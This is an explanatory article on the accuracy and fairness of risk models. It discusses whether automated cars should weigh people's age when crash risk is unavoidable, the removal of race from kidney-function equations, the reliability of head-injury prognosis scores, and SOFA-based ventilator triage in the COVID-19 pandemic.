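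That condition is easier to meet than the German commission's test. Suppose automated cars would cut serious injuries among a city's drivers from 100 a year to 60. Moving some risk from cyclists to drivers could raise the drivers' figure to 90 and still meet the condition. Drivers would be better off than they are today, though worse off than with software that didn't shift the risk.

Bonnefon and colleagues also allow cars to be more careful around wheelchair users, people with impaired sight, and young children, who move unpredictably. They treat an unavoidable crash as an extreme case of ordinary risk management, partly because it is hard to say when a risky situation becomes a dilemma. They consider the car's behaviour in such a crash acceptable by default if the car distributed risk properly beforehand and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. But they warn that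 letting a car actively choose to hit a specific person may be unethical and illegal.

Britain may take a different approach from Germany. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles but no ban on weighting by personal characteristics. Under the proposals, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" (Principle 6) and be considerate around people more at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people (Principle 7). The consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

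### What a car that ignores age gets wrong

In the earlier pedestrian example, the risk of serious or fatal injury was 15% for a man of 20 and 50% for a man of 80, but a car that ignored age would use about 25% for both. Suppose the car can't avoid endangering one of them, and that in 1,000 such emergencies, steering left would hit the older man 100 times and steering right would hit the younger man 120 times.

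| | Steer left, towards the man of 80 | Steer right, towards the man of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 100 | 120 |
| Serious injuries if the car ignores age | 25 | 30 |
| Serious injuries if the formula is right about age | 50 | 18 |

The car steers left because its injury estimate is lower there, but it seriously injures 50 people instead of 18. The size of the age effect is uncertain, but even at the low end of the 95% interval, the car would seriously injure 32 people instead of 25.

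Ignoring sex matters much less than ignoring age. For 42-year-olds in the same collision, the pedestrian formula gives a risk of 27% for a woman and 25% for a man.

The ban makes no difference when the car couldn't have detected someone's age. A camera may distinguish a very old pedestrian from a young adult, but it will rarely get a good view of an oncoming driver. The ban also makes no difference when the car can protect both people by slowing down. Hölzer argues that braking should be the default in a crash, not evasive steering. A car that only brakes doesn't have to compare the two men.

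### Arguments for the ban

Supporters of the ban can accept these numbers and still hold that equal treatment matters more than accuracy about individuals. A car could use age to count an old person's life for less because fewer years remain, which disadvantages older people. It could also use age to predict that an old person is more easily hurt, which usually protects them. Rule 9 prohibits both uses. The German Act and the EU regulation prohibit "weighting", which clearly covers counting a life for less but may not cover predicting injury, especially since the EU regulation also tells developers to consider vulnerability.

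Equal treatment therefore doesn't settle whether the software should use age. Using the same estimate for both men treats them alike in one sense but protects the older man less well. Still, there is a practical reason to ban both uses. Once the software uses people's ages, a small change to its weights could turn extra protection for older people into a disadvantage, and outsiders might not notice.

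Age also differs from sex and race, because everyone who reaches 80 was once 20. A policy that protects people more when they are frail and less when they are sturdy could lower most people's lifetime risk. This resembles the German commission's vaccination argument, although rule 9 forbids such a policy. But people who die young would not benefit, and today's young people would bear the extra risk first, trusting that the policy would still exist when they were old.

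A better argument for the ban is that it stops cars from shifting risk onto people because they are robust. On the central estimate, a car that minimised serious injuries would accept up to 3.4 extra collisions with the younger man to prevent one with the older. Each shift might be tiny, but the same people would bear the added risk every time. A car that took helmets into account could also steer towards cyclists who wear them. Many people would find that unfair even if it reduced total injuries, and better estimates wouldn't resolve the objection. A ban on weighing personal characteristics offers only partial protection, however, because a car may still shift risk towards people in large, strong vehicles.

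Supporters can also reply that the type of road user captures much of the difference in vulnerability. This is true when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, because the people in the car are in far less danger regardless of age. It is less true when the choice is between two separate collisions, such as hitting a cyclist or an oncoming car head-on. In the first overtaking example, a higher injury rate among oncoming drivers reversed the choice, and a road with many elderly drivers might have an unusually high rate. The type of road user also can't indicate which of two pedestrians is more vulnerable.

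A car that ignores age could therefore lower total injuries while raising them among older people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that the public is unlikely to accept a fall in total harm if harm to an identifiable group rises, especially a vulnerable group such as children or the elderly. Developers can check for this without giving the car anyone's age, by comparing injury records across age groups afterwards. The bans allow this because they restrict only how the car chooses between people. If the records showed that older pedestrians were being injured more, the maker could lower its cars' speeds on the streets where those injuries happened.

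### Removing race from kidney equations

American medicine has already dropped a personal characteristic, race, from a formula used to estimate kidney function. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured GFR.

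Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor substitute for whatever causes the difference. The multiplier also made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay specialist care and access to a transplant. In 2021, Inker and colleagues published an equation that omits race in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared estimates with directly measured GFR, which is given in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface.

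| Equation | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier made the estimates less accurate only for Black patients. Refitting the equation split the error between the groups, but the gap between their median errors was still about 7.5, compared with 3.2 when the equation included race. A car that ignores age also makes estimates that are too low for one group and too high for the other. Refitting hardly reduced overall accuracy, however. With both the old and the new equations, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value.

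A small change in the estimate can affect when someone becomes eligible for a transplant. In the United States, adults who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney from a deceased donor when their GFR is 20 or lower. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives 21.5 if he is Black and 18.6 if he is not, so he qualifies only if he is not Black. The 2021 equation gives 19.7 regardless of race, so he qualifies either way.

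The national transplant network prohibited race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to identify Black candidates whom the old calculation had delayed and to credit them with the lost time. Hospitals therefore had to use patients' race to work out who was owed time. By mid-March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,300 people had been credited with an average of two years of waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Some would have received one anyway. The correction didn't increase the supply of kidneys, so it also moved other candidates down the list.

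Doctors can recover some of the lost accuracy by also measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using creatinine and cystatin C, without race, was more accurate than the one using creatinine alone and had smaller differences between the groups. A car has no comparable way to test for brittle bones in an emergency.

The kidney equations give little support for making cars ignore age. The new equations removed race but still use age and sex. Race changed the old estimate by 16%, whereas being 80 rather than 20 more than tripled the pedestrian's estimated risk. The race adjustment also worked against a group that already had worse access to transplants, while using age to predict injury would usually protect the more vulnerable person. The best reason to ignore age is still that repeatedly shifting danger onto young and sturdy people is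 unfair.

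## Medical risk scores applied to one patient

Doctors can't check one patient's estimated risk of death against a direct measurement, as they can with kidney function, because they only observe whether the patient dies or survives. The CRASH head-injury model is a good example of what a doctor can still learn about one person from a carefully built score.

CRASH estimates a head-injury patient's chance of dying within 14 days and of being dead or severely disabled after six months. The MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators built it from data on 10,008 adults in a trial of steroid treatment (*Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury*, 2008). Few earlier head-injury models had used nearly as many patients. The basic version uses the patient's age, their score on the Glasgow Coma Scale (which rates consciousness from 3 to 15), whether their pupils react to light, and whether they have a major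 injury elsewhere in the body. The CT version adds five findings from a brain scan. Both versions had c-statistics above 0.80 in the trial data.

### What the interval covers

The hypothetical 54-year-old mentioned earlier has a 59% risk of death or severe disability (95% interval 47.7% to 69.3%) and a 41% chance of recovering enough to live independently. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the limited data behind the model and assumes the formula has the right form.

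Like the band around an injury risk curve, it doesn't show how much patients with the same details differ. Pisică, Mikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The CBI-M framework for characterization of traumatic brain injury*, refitted the CT version of CRASH to recent patients and compared it with a fuller model that included blood markers of brain damage and more medical history. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it accounted for differences in outcome. For death or severe disability, the score was 0.25 for the refitted model and 0.52 for the fuller one in Europe, and 0.54 and 0.61 in the United States. They didn't test calibration, and half the European blood samples were taken more than 13 hours after the injury, so the fuller model isn't ready to replace CRASH on arrival at hospital. But the European result suggests that patients with the same CRASH score often differ in ways that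 doctors could measure.

The interval is also calculated as if the patient's details were exact. In the trial, patients with a coma score of 3, the lowest possible, died less often than patients with a score of 4. The collaborators suspect that doctors had recorded some sedated patients as 3. A sedated 54-year-old could therefore appear more badly injured than they are, and the interval would be no wider.

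Doctors can select the patient's country in the online calculator, which makes the result look more personal than it is. The calculator has only two sets of formulas, one for high-income countries and one for the rest, according to LSHTM, the London public health school that hosts it. Three-quarters of the trial's patients came from low- and middle-income countries, so an estimate for a German or British patient is based on roughly 2,500 people.

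### One person's risk in a thousand models

Statisticians call a model unstable if its predictions change a lot when someone rebuilds it from a different sample of the same size. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) demonstrates this with simulated patients, whose true risks were known because the researchers set them. Half the population would have the outcome. Each person's risk depended on a single measurement, but the researchers also gave the model ten irrelevant ones, as someone might who didn't know which mattered. For each of several sample sizes, from 50 to 5,000 people, they drew 1,000 samples, built a model from each, and applied all the models to the same 100,000 people.

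With samples of 100, one person whose true risk was about 50% received estimates from 14% to 85%. The estimates varied because, by chance, some samples made the irrelevant measurements look useful or the relevant one look more or less predictive than it was. With samples of 5,000, the estimates for a person with a true risk of 50% stayed within about ten percentage points of that figure.

The average prediction across the whole population varied much less, falling between 42% and 58% in 95% of the models built from 100 people. A sample of 385 people meets a recommended minimum for estimating the overall risk in this population, but Riley and Collins found that individual estimates still varied widely at that size.

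Researchers with real patients have only one sample and don't know anyone's true risk. They can imitate new samples by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from their own data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and others not at all. The researchers then rebuild the model from scratch on this new sample and repeat the process hundreds of times.

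In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023), Riley, Pate and colleagues repeatedly rebuilt a model that estimates a heart-attack patient's risk of dying within 30 days. When they used data on all 40,830 patients, 7% of whom died in that time, the rebuilt models gave a patient with an estimated risk of 20% between 15% and 25%. When they used only 500 of the patients, 35 of whom died, a patient with the same estimate could receive anything from about 0% to 80%.

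The c-statistic hardly reflected the problem. The small model scored 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 of the model built from everyone, and 95% of its rebuilt versions scored between 0.77 and 0.82. The c-statistic depends on the ranking of all the patients, so large errors for a few barely affect it. The range from 0% to 80% exaggerates the typical error, because it includes the most extreme of 500 models. On average, a patient's estimate moved by only 2.3 percentage points, because most patients had a low risk in every model. The patient whose estimate moved the most had an average change of 14 points.

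Instability doesn't always matter. If a doctor would treat anyone with a risk above 10%, an estimate of 30% leads to the same decision as an estimate of 90%. Riley and colleagues add that prescribing statins to people above a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease may reduce disease in the population even if many individual estimates are unstable. The same argument for a car that shifts risk would depend on its errors about individuals averaging out. They might not, because the manufacturer would build the model once and install it in every car. If its sample happened to make older drivers of small cars look sturdier than they are, every car would make the same mistake about them, and more driving would not correct it.

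Small samples and weak methods are common in medicine. Riley and colleagues report in their 2025 article that a review of 606 models for predicting COVID-19 patients' outcomes rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias. Those 545 models were probably less accurate than published, and their predicted risks probably didn't match what happened. The rating is a judgement about methods, though, so it doesn't prove that each model gave wrong answers.

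### CRASH in new patients

A model built on a large sample is more stable, but its predictions can still be wrong for a different group of patients. Dijkland, Retel Helmrich and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Prediction after Moderate and Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, tested CRASH on 1,742 patients treated in Europe and Israel between 2014 and 2017. Their median age was 51, compared with 33 in the original trial. The model still ranked patients well, with c-statistics from 0.82 to 0.88. The basic version's predictions were about right, but the CT version strongly overestimated the risk of death and disability.

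The original researchers had found the opposite when they tested the model on 8,509 patients from older studies, where the CT version was very well calibrated and the basic version less so. Good calibration in one group of patients is therefore weak evidence that the same formula will be well calibrated in another.

Dijkland and colleagues also tested IMPACT, a similar family of head-injury models. In the worst result for either family, the predicted odds were about 7.5 times the actual odds. With an error that large, the 54-year-old's true risk would be 16% instead of the predicted 59%, far below the bottom of the interval. Most of the errors were much smaller. But the interval doesn't account for errors of this kind, because it is valid only if the new patient comes from the same population as the patients used to build the model.

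Other checks have found CRASH too pessimistic. Majdan, Lingsma and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of IMPACT, CRASH and Nijmegen models in predicting six month outcome*, tested its basic version and two other families of models on 778 Austrian patients, who did better than every model predicted. A Norwegian study, *Mortality and One-Year Functional Outcome in Elderly and Very Old Patients*, followed 97 people aged 65 or over with severe head injuries, 48 of whom (49%) died within 14 days. The study reports that the odds of death predicted by CRASH were 2.65 times the observed odds, which implies a predicted death rate of about 72%.

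The Norwegian study also reports that CRASH predicted a bad outcome for every patient, while only 72% had one after a year. This is weaker evidence against CRASH than it seems, because if every patient had a 72% risk, a bad outcome would have been more likely than not for each of them, and 28% would still have done well.

#### Predictions that make themselves true

Calibration checks assume that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, but in intensive care it can. Muehlschlegel, Rajajee and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, report that roughly 80% of deaths from these injuries follow a decision to withdraw life support. If doctors and relatives stop treatment because the outlook seems hopeless, the patient dies and the forecast appears correct, even if the patient would have recovered. The studies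 behind CRASH and IMPACT didn't account for this. In European hospitals, the share of such deaths that follow withdrawal ranges from 0 to 96%, so a formula fitted to one hospital's deaths may partly reflect how readily doctors there withdraw life support.

The guidelines rate CRASH as "moderately reliable" and tell doctors to describe its result to families as an estimate "subject to considerable uncertainty". They also advise giving full treatment for at least three days, and preferably one to two weeks, before making a prognosis. Dijkland and colleagues recommend against using either family of models for decisions about individual patients, but support using them in research and to compare hospitals.

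#### Repairing or replacing a model

If a model ranks people well but gets their risks wrong, researchers can often repair it with local data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether a patient with chest pain has a blocked coronary artery. Its developers used 5,677 patients from Europe and America, 31% of whom had the disease. Researchers later tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had the disease. Its predicted odds there were on average nearly three times too high, even though the disease was more common than among the patients used to develop the model.

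The predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63 (a slope of 1 means the spread of predicted risks is right). If the model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the true ratio was closer to four (10^0.63 = 4.3). This is the worse of the two faults for shifting risk. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration. Doctors can also switch to a better-calibrated model. When researchers tested QRISK2 and NICE Framingham on 2 million British patients, QRISK2 was better calibrated.

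### A biopsy at a 5% threshold

Uncertainty in a model can occasionally change the best estimate. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man decides to have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The fitted formula gives 5.1%, so he should have the biopsy. But when the researchers rebuild the model repeatedly from bootstrap samples, his median risk is 4.3%, and a few high values pull the mean up to 4.7%. If he uses the mean as his estimate, he should not have the biopsy.

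The man's threshold shows how he weighs the two possible mistakes. At a risk of exactly 5% he doesn't mind which he chooses, so finding five cancers must be worth 95 unnecessary biopsies to him, or 19 for each cancer. If *p* is his risk, and one unnecessary biopsy counts as one unit of harm, then:

expected gain from a biopsy = 19 × p − (1 − p) = 20p − 1

At 5.1% the expected gain from a biopsy is 0.02, and at 4.7% it is −0.06. The decision reverses, but the wrong choice does him on average only 6% of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. Wrong choices close to a threshold usually do little harm, as long as the corrected estimate is about right.

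The formula uses only the mean risk. If two men both have a mean risk of 4.7%, the recommendation is against a biopsy for both, even if one man's interval is 4% to 5.5% and the other's is 0.5% to 20%. The width of the interval matters in deciding whether to find out more first, since the man with the wider interval has much more to gain from another test.

### Whether patients should see the interval

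Many risk calculators, including IMPACT's, show a single number, but CRASH displays an interval. Critics such as Kattan and Gerds consider intervals an unnecessary complication in many consultations. A doctor who tells a patient that 30 of 100 people like them will die within five years has already expressed uncertainty, because nobody knows who the 30 will be. If the doctor adds that the 30 might be 20 or 40, the patient has to think about the probability of a probability.

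It could also frighten patients or reduce their trust in the doctor. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution, because this kind of uncertainty may be upsetting and hard to understand. The biopsy calculation gives the critics another argument, which is that a patient who has to choose now and can't get more information needs only the mean.

Patients whom Riley and colleagues consulted, however, generally wanted to know how uncertain their predictions were. A relative of a patient with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival and later wondered how reliable that figure was. Knowing its uncertainty might have changed the treatment they chose. The relative accepted that some families would rather not know, and that the uncertainty may be irrelevant when only one treatment exists.

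Intervals can also show that a model works less well for some groups. Riley and colleagues cite a model that estimated cancer patients' need for urgent care after starting chemotherapy. Its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for others, which single numbers would not have shown.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Riley and colleagues want every model to come with uncertainty estimates, but they don't want doctors to recite them to every patient. The critics' best arguments are about talking with a worried patient, and don't apply to regulators or engineers. Anyone deciding whether to use a model should see its uncertainty intervals and also check how it performed on new patients, which the intervals don't measure.

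### Accepting uncertainty for oneself

Suppose a model estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. Riley and colleagues suggest that a man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests. Each man is weighing a possible cancer against the burden of finding it, and is free to ignore the model. Both choices can be right because each man would bear the consequences of his own.

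An oncoming driver has none of these choices when a car moves towards them to give a cyclist more room. The driver didn't set the threshold and can't ask for a better estimate. If the model underestimates the danger to the driver, the driver faces more risk than it estimated, while the cyclist gets the benefit. A patient's decision to accept a rough estimate for their own benefit therefore doesn't show that other people should accept one when someone else benefits.

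However, medical consent is often incomplete. Most patients with severe head injuries can't choose for themselves, so their relatives decide based on what the patient would have wanted. Muehlschlegel and colleagues judged that most people would think it worse to lose a patient who might have recovered than to endure a long period of uncertainty, so they required strong evidence before recommending any predictor of a bad outcome. They set this demanding standard for decisions made on the patient's own behalf, but the stakes are also much higher than in overtaking, because withdrawing life support nearly always leads to death.

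Supporters of shifting risk can reasonably reply that the cyclist hasn't agreed to any danger either, so leaving the car where it is also exposes someone to a risk they never accepted. Drivers might agree in advance to a policy that protects them whenever they cycle. But a driver could reasonably agree only if the estimates were about right for people like them, and a model can be right on average while being badly wrong about a small group. Consent can't make up for that error, so the case for moving the car depends on how accurate the model is for the people it puts at risk. The same is true for patients when hospitals use scores to ration ventilators or donated livers.

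## Ventilator triage scores in the COVID-19 pandemic

In spring 2020, New York City's hospitals feared that they would run out of ventilators. Many US states already had plans for such a shortage or wrote them that year. These plans, called crisis standards of care, gave priority to the patients most likely to survive, and most used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to estimate a patient's chance of survival.

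### How points became priority

SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. A European working group developed it in 1994 for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, quote the group's original description of the score as "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications". They also cite a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used SOFA to predict outcomes.

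State plans grouped the totals into priority bands. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares three groupings that other states and hospitals widely copied.

| Plan | Top priority | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more |
| New York | 0–7 | 8–11 | – | 12 or more |
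| Maryland | 0–8 | 9–11 | 12–14 | 15 or more |

A hypothetical patient's lungs pass too little oxygen into the blood even with breathing support (3 points). Their platelet count and blood pressure are slightly low (1 point each), their creatinine is 3.4 milligrams per decilitre (2 points), and their liver and brain are normal. With a total of 7, the patient would get top priority in New York and Maryland but second priority in Pennsylvania. If their creatinine were 3.5, their kidneys would score 3, raising the total to 8, and they would drop to second priority in New York. The Pennsylvania and Maryland plans also lower the priority of people with serious chronic illnesses.

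### How well the score predicted deaths

The table shows how much the share of patients who died in each of New York's bands varied across three groups. Miller and colleagues analysed 111,885 intensive-care stays from 2014 and 2015. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,707 admissions of ventilated patients in Rochester, New York, in 2020 and 2021, about a third of them with COVID-19. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) covers one hospital system at the height of the spring 2020 surge.

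| SOFA score | Intensive care, 2014–15 | On ventilators, Rochester | On ventilators, New York City surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 5% | 24% | 60% |
| 8–11 | 21% | 44% | 69% |
| 12 or more | 50% | 52% | 78% |

A patient in the top band during the surge was more likely to die than a patient in the lowest band before the pandemic. The bands stayed in the same order in all three groups, and a hospital needs only the order to choose between patients. But in the surge the bands' death rates were much closer together, and only the difference between the top and the lowest was statistically significant. Missing tests made this worse, because doctors and researchers usually count a missing organ score as 0. In the surge, 31% of the patients in the top band lacked at least three of the six organ scores. Only 20% of those patients survived, about the same as in the lowest band.

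SOFA's c-statistics were poor too. Among 2,648 patients admitted with COVID-19 to Yale's hospitals, Sherak and colleagues found a c-statistic of 0.68 for SOFA and 0.80 for age alone. Among those in intensive care, the figures were 0.56 and 0.70. SOFA did better than age in intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, at 0.74 against 0.63. One possible reason SOFA did worse in COVID-19 patients is that many arrived with only their lungs failing and their other organs failed later.

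*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) tested the SOFA score on patients who needed life support at ten hospitals in and around St Louis, in a sample chosen so that 90% had COVID-19. SOFA's c-statistic was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the c-statistic for New York's bands was 0.51.

The score predicted deaths more accurately at some hospitals. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports a c-statistic of 0.88 for 320 COVID-19 patients with severe breathing problems at Henry Ford Hospital. Only 111 of them needed a breathing tube, so the group probably included a wider range of illness, which makes ranking easier than it would be under a ventilator plan, where all the patients are very ill.

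Some cut-offs were also too pessimistic. In the Yale data, 33% of patients with a score of 6 or more died, though many guidelines took such a score to mean that a patient was unlikely to survive.

### Errors by race and age

SOFA's kidney points depend on creatinine, which averages higher in Black patients, so the score could make them look sicker than they are. In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) tested how well SOFA predicted deaths among 113,158 Black and White patients (27,644 of them Black) admitted to 27 hospitals with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. LAPS2, a score based on laboratory tests, erred in the same directions, but it was better calibrated and better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived (c-statistic 0.76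 against 0.68).

Ashana and colleagues then simulated a popular state plan and compared its priority bands with observed deaths. The plan wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients, about 2,600 people, out of the top band. According to Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, an account by one of the researchers, these patients made up about 81% of the Black patients in the lower bands. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error.

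Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern. In the top priority band of New York's plan, 4.0% of Black patients and 5.1% of White patients died. To count the people affected, they raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, which equalized the odds of death among the Black and White patients who would qualify. This change gave higher priority to between 2.3% and 15.6% of Black patients, depending on the plan and the severity of the shortage.

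That method probably overstates the problem. Under New York's plan in a severe shortage, it would move Black patients who score 8 or 9 to a higher priority. But among patients who scored 8 to 11, Black patients died slightly more often than White patients (22% against 21%, before adjusting for differences between hospitals). Equal averages don't show that a Black patient who scored 8 was as likely to survive as a White patient who scored 7.

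Evidence from COVID-19 patients is mixed on whether triage scores disadvantage Black patients. At Yale, Black and White patients with the same score had similar death rates when that score was 3 or more, so the score wasn't miscalibrated by race in that range. But Black patients had 1.5 times the odds of scoring 6 or more, so a triage plan would still have given a larger share of them low priority. In Rochester, White patients had slightly higher scores, and every plan that Herington and colleagues simulated gave ventilators to Black and Hispanic patients a little more often. They suspect this is because of which patients went to which of the area's hospitals.

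Errors by age were much larger than errors by race. Hermsen and colleagues adjusted SOFA to the local death rate in St Louis. The adjusted score predicted that 13.6% of Black patients would die, and 12.0% did. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 and 14% of those over 80 would die, but 5% and 31% did. Adding age to the score corrected most of the error by age and some of the error by race.

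Many states removed age from their triage plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. A hospital that used age to predict survival would give older people lower priority for ventilators, whereas a self-driving car would mostly use age to protect them.

### Withholding, withdrawing and breaking ties

When a hospital withholds a ventilator, it chooses between patients who need one at about the same time. The triage score has to rank those patients correctly and must not overestimate one group's risk more than another's.

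Withdrawing a ventilator to give it to someone else requires more accurate estimates than assigning an unused one. The hospital has to compare a patient who has been on the machine for days with one who has just arrived, and a score of 9 may mean something different for each. Withdrawal also ends treatment that is keeping someone alive, so a mistake kills a patient who would have recovered. Even so, 22 of the 26 state guidelines reviewed in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* discussed withdrawal.

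Taking ventilators away from patients already on them could account for nearly all the rationing. Walsh and colleagues simulated New York's plan on the 674 patients who needed ventilators during 15 days of the surge. All of these patients had actually received one, so the researchers knew how each had fared with it. They assumed that anyone who lost a ventilator or didn't get one would die. In the simulation, about 164 patients went without, and 94% of them had a ventilator taken away.

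The plan would have moved about 154 ventilators from one patient to another. About 71 of the patients who would have lost a ventilator actually survived, compared with about 53 of those who would have received one. On that simple count, moving the ventilators would have led to about 18 more deaths. Survival was 44% among all the patients the plan would have left without a ventilator and 35% among the recipients, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

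Much of the trouble came from how the plan judged patients who had been on a ventilator for a week or more. It put them in the lowest band if their score was still between 8 and 11, or was lower but not improving. This group made up nearly half of the patients who lost a ventilator, but some patients recover slowly, and 61% of the group had survived.

Walsh and colleagues tried dividing the lowest band by each patient's current score. Of the patients who then went without a ventilator, only 25% would have survived, but the number going without rose by about 24. They tested this change on the same patients whose data had revealed the flaw, so it may work less well for other patients.

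Repeated scores may predict death better than the first score alone. *Serial SOFA-score trends in ICU-admitted COVID-19 patients as predictor of 28-day mortality* reports a c-statistic of 0.57 for a patient's initial score and 0.77 for the average over their stay. But a hospital deciding on day five doesn't have that average yet, and the average includes scores from a patient's last days, when death is easy to predict.

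Many patients would tie under New York's plan, which then chooses between them by lottery. In Rochester, 86% of patients fell into the plan's top band, so two patients picked at random would be in the same band about three times in four. The lottery needs no estimate of survival, but the bands have to group people with similar chances. Among the Rochester patients, 90% of those aged 25 to 34 survived, compared with 50% of those over 85, yet the plan could treat a patient from each group as tied. Breaking ties by exact score would require more accuracy than the bands do, and a c-statistic of 0.54 is only slightly better than chance.

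### How often hospitals used the plans

States activated crisis standards more often than hospitals rationed ventilators by score. Arizona and New Mexico were the only states to officially activate crisis standards in 2020, according to ASTHO's *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions*. Arizona let hospitals decide whether to apply them (Network for Public Health Law, 2022). In September 2021, Idaho extended its crisis standards statewide (Associated Press, *COVID-19 surge forces health care rationing in parts of West*, 2021). Alaska activated its standards for 20 facilities that October, and the state's largest hospital began using a triage team to ration care (Advisory Board, 2021).

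Walsh and colleagues mention one case of ventilator rationing under New York's plan, in New York City during the spring 2020 surge. None of the 22 hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied activated crisis standards. Informal rationing may have been more common. ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service for health emergencies, warns in a template for hospital plans that many clinicians had to make allocation decisions without institutional support. The evidence about the scores therefore comes almost entirely from simulations.

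### Lotteries, wider bands and corrections for disadvantage

A lottery gives everyone who needs a ventilator the same chance of getting one, and it requires no prediction. Herington and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many more lives other rules would save. They randomly paired the Rochester patients, with one ventilator per pair, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. With a lottery, 363 of every 1,000 patients survived.

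| Rule | Extra lives saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Maryland: SOFA bands and severe chronic illness | 8.5 |
| New York: SOFA bands | 13 |
| Exact SOFA score | 17 |
| Colorado: SOFA bands, chronic illness and age | 26 |
| Age in ten-year bands | 29 |

If doctors had known exactly who would survive, the same procedure would have saved about 100 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery. New York's plan achieved about an eighth of that gain, and age bands achieved less than a third. The advantage of any rule shrinks when the shortage is mild. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, age bands saved only 5 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery. The simulation left out taking ventilators from patients already on them, which in New York City could have made the state's plan worse than leaving the ventilators where they were.

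Wide bands are morally appealing because they treat patients with nearly the same score alike. But if the score contains useful information, fewer patients survive under wide bands. New York's bands saved about 3.5 fewer lives per 1,000 than the exact score, a loss some people would accept for a simpler rule.

Compared with a lottery, age bands saved 102 more lives per 1,000 Black patients and 144 more per 1,000 Hispanic patients, but only 4 more per 1,000 White patients, who were older on average. New York's plan saved 11 to 16 more per 1,000 in each group. Herington and colleagues describe choosing New York's plan for the sake of equality as "levelling down", because it gives up large gains for Black and Hispanic patients. But about 9 more White patients per 1,000 would die under age bands than under New York's plan, so White patients would have some reason to object to the switch.

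Miller and colleagues describe two ways to account for disadvantage. A hospital could break ties in favour of patients from poorer neighbourhoods, using an index of unemployment, disability and other social conditions. Or it could reserve some ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and rank patients only within each category. Reserves have an advantage when a score is miscalibrated, because the hospital never has to compare an inflated estimate in one category with an accurate one in another. But a reserve based on postcodes would only partly correct an error that varies by race.

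### Revisions since 2023

Some states have continued to revise their plans. Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary Oregon Crisis Care Guidance* summarises public comments on the state's 2024 draft. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a larger simulation in *Simulating crisis triage*. It compares eight strategies, including a lottery and first come, first served, on 2,365 New York City patients, and covers both withholding and withdrawing treatment. They plan to publish the results separately.

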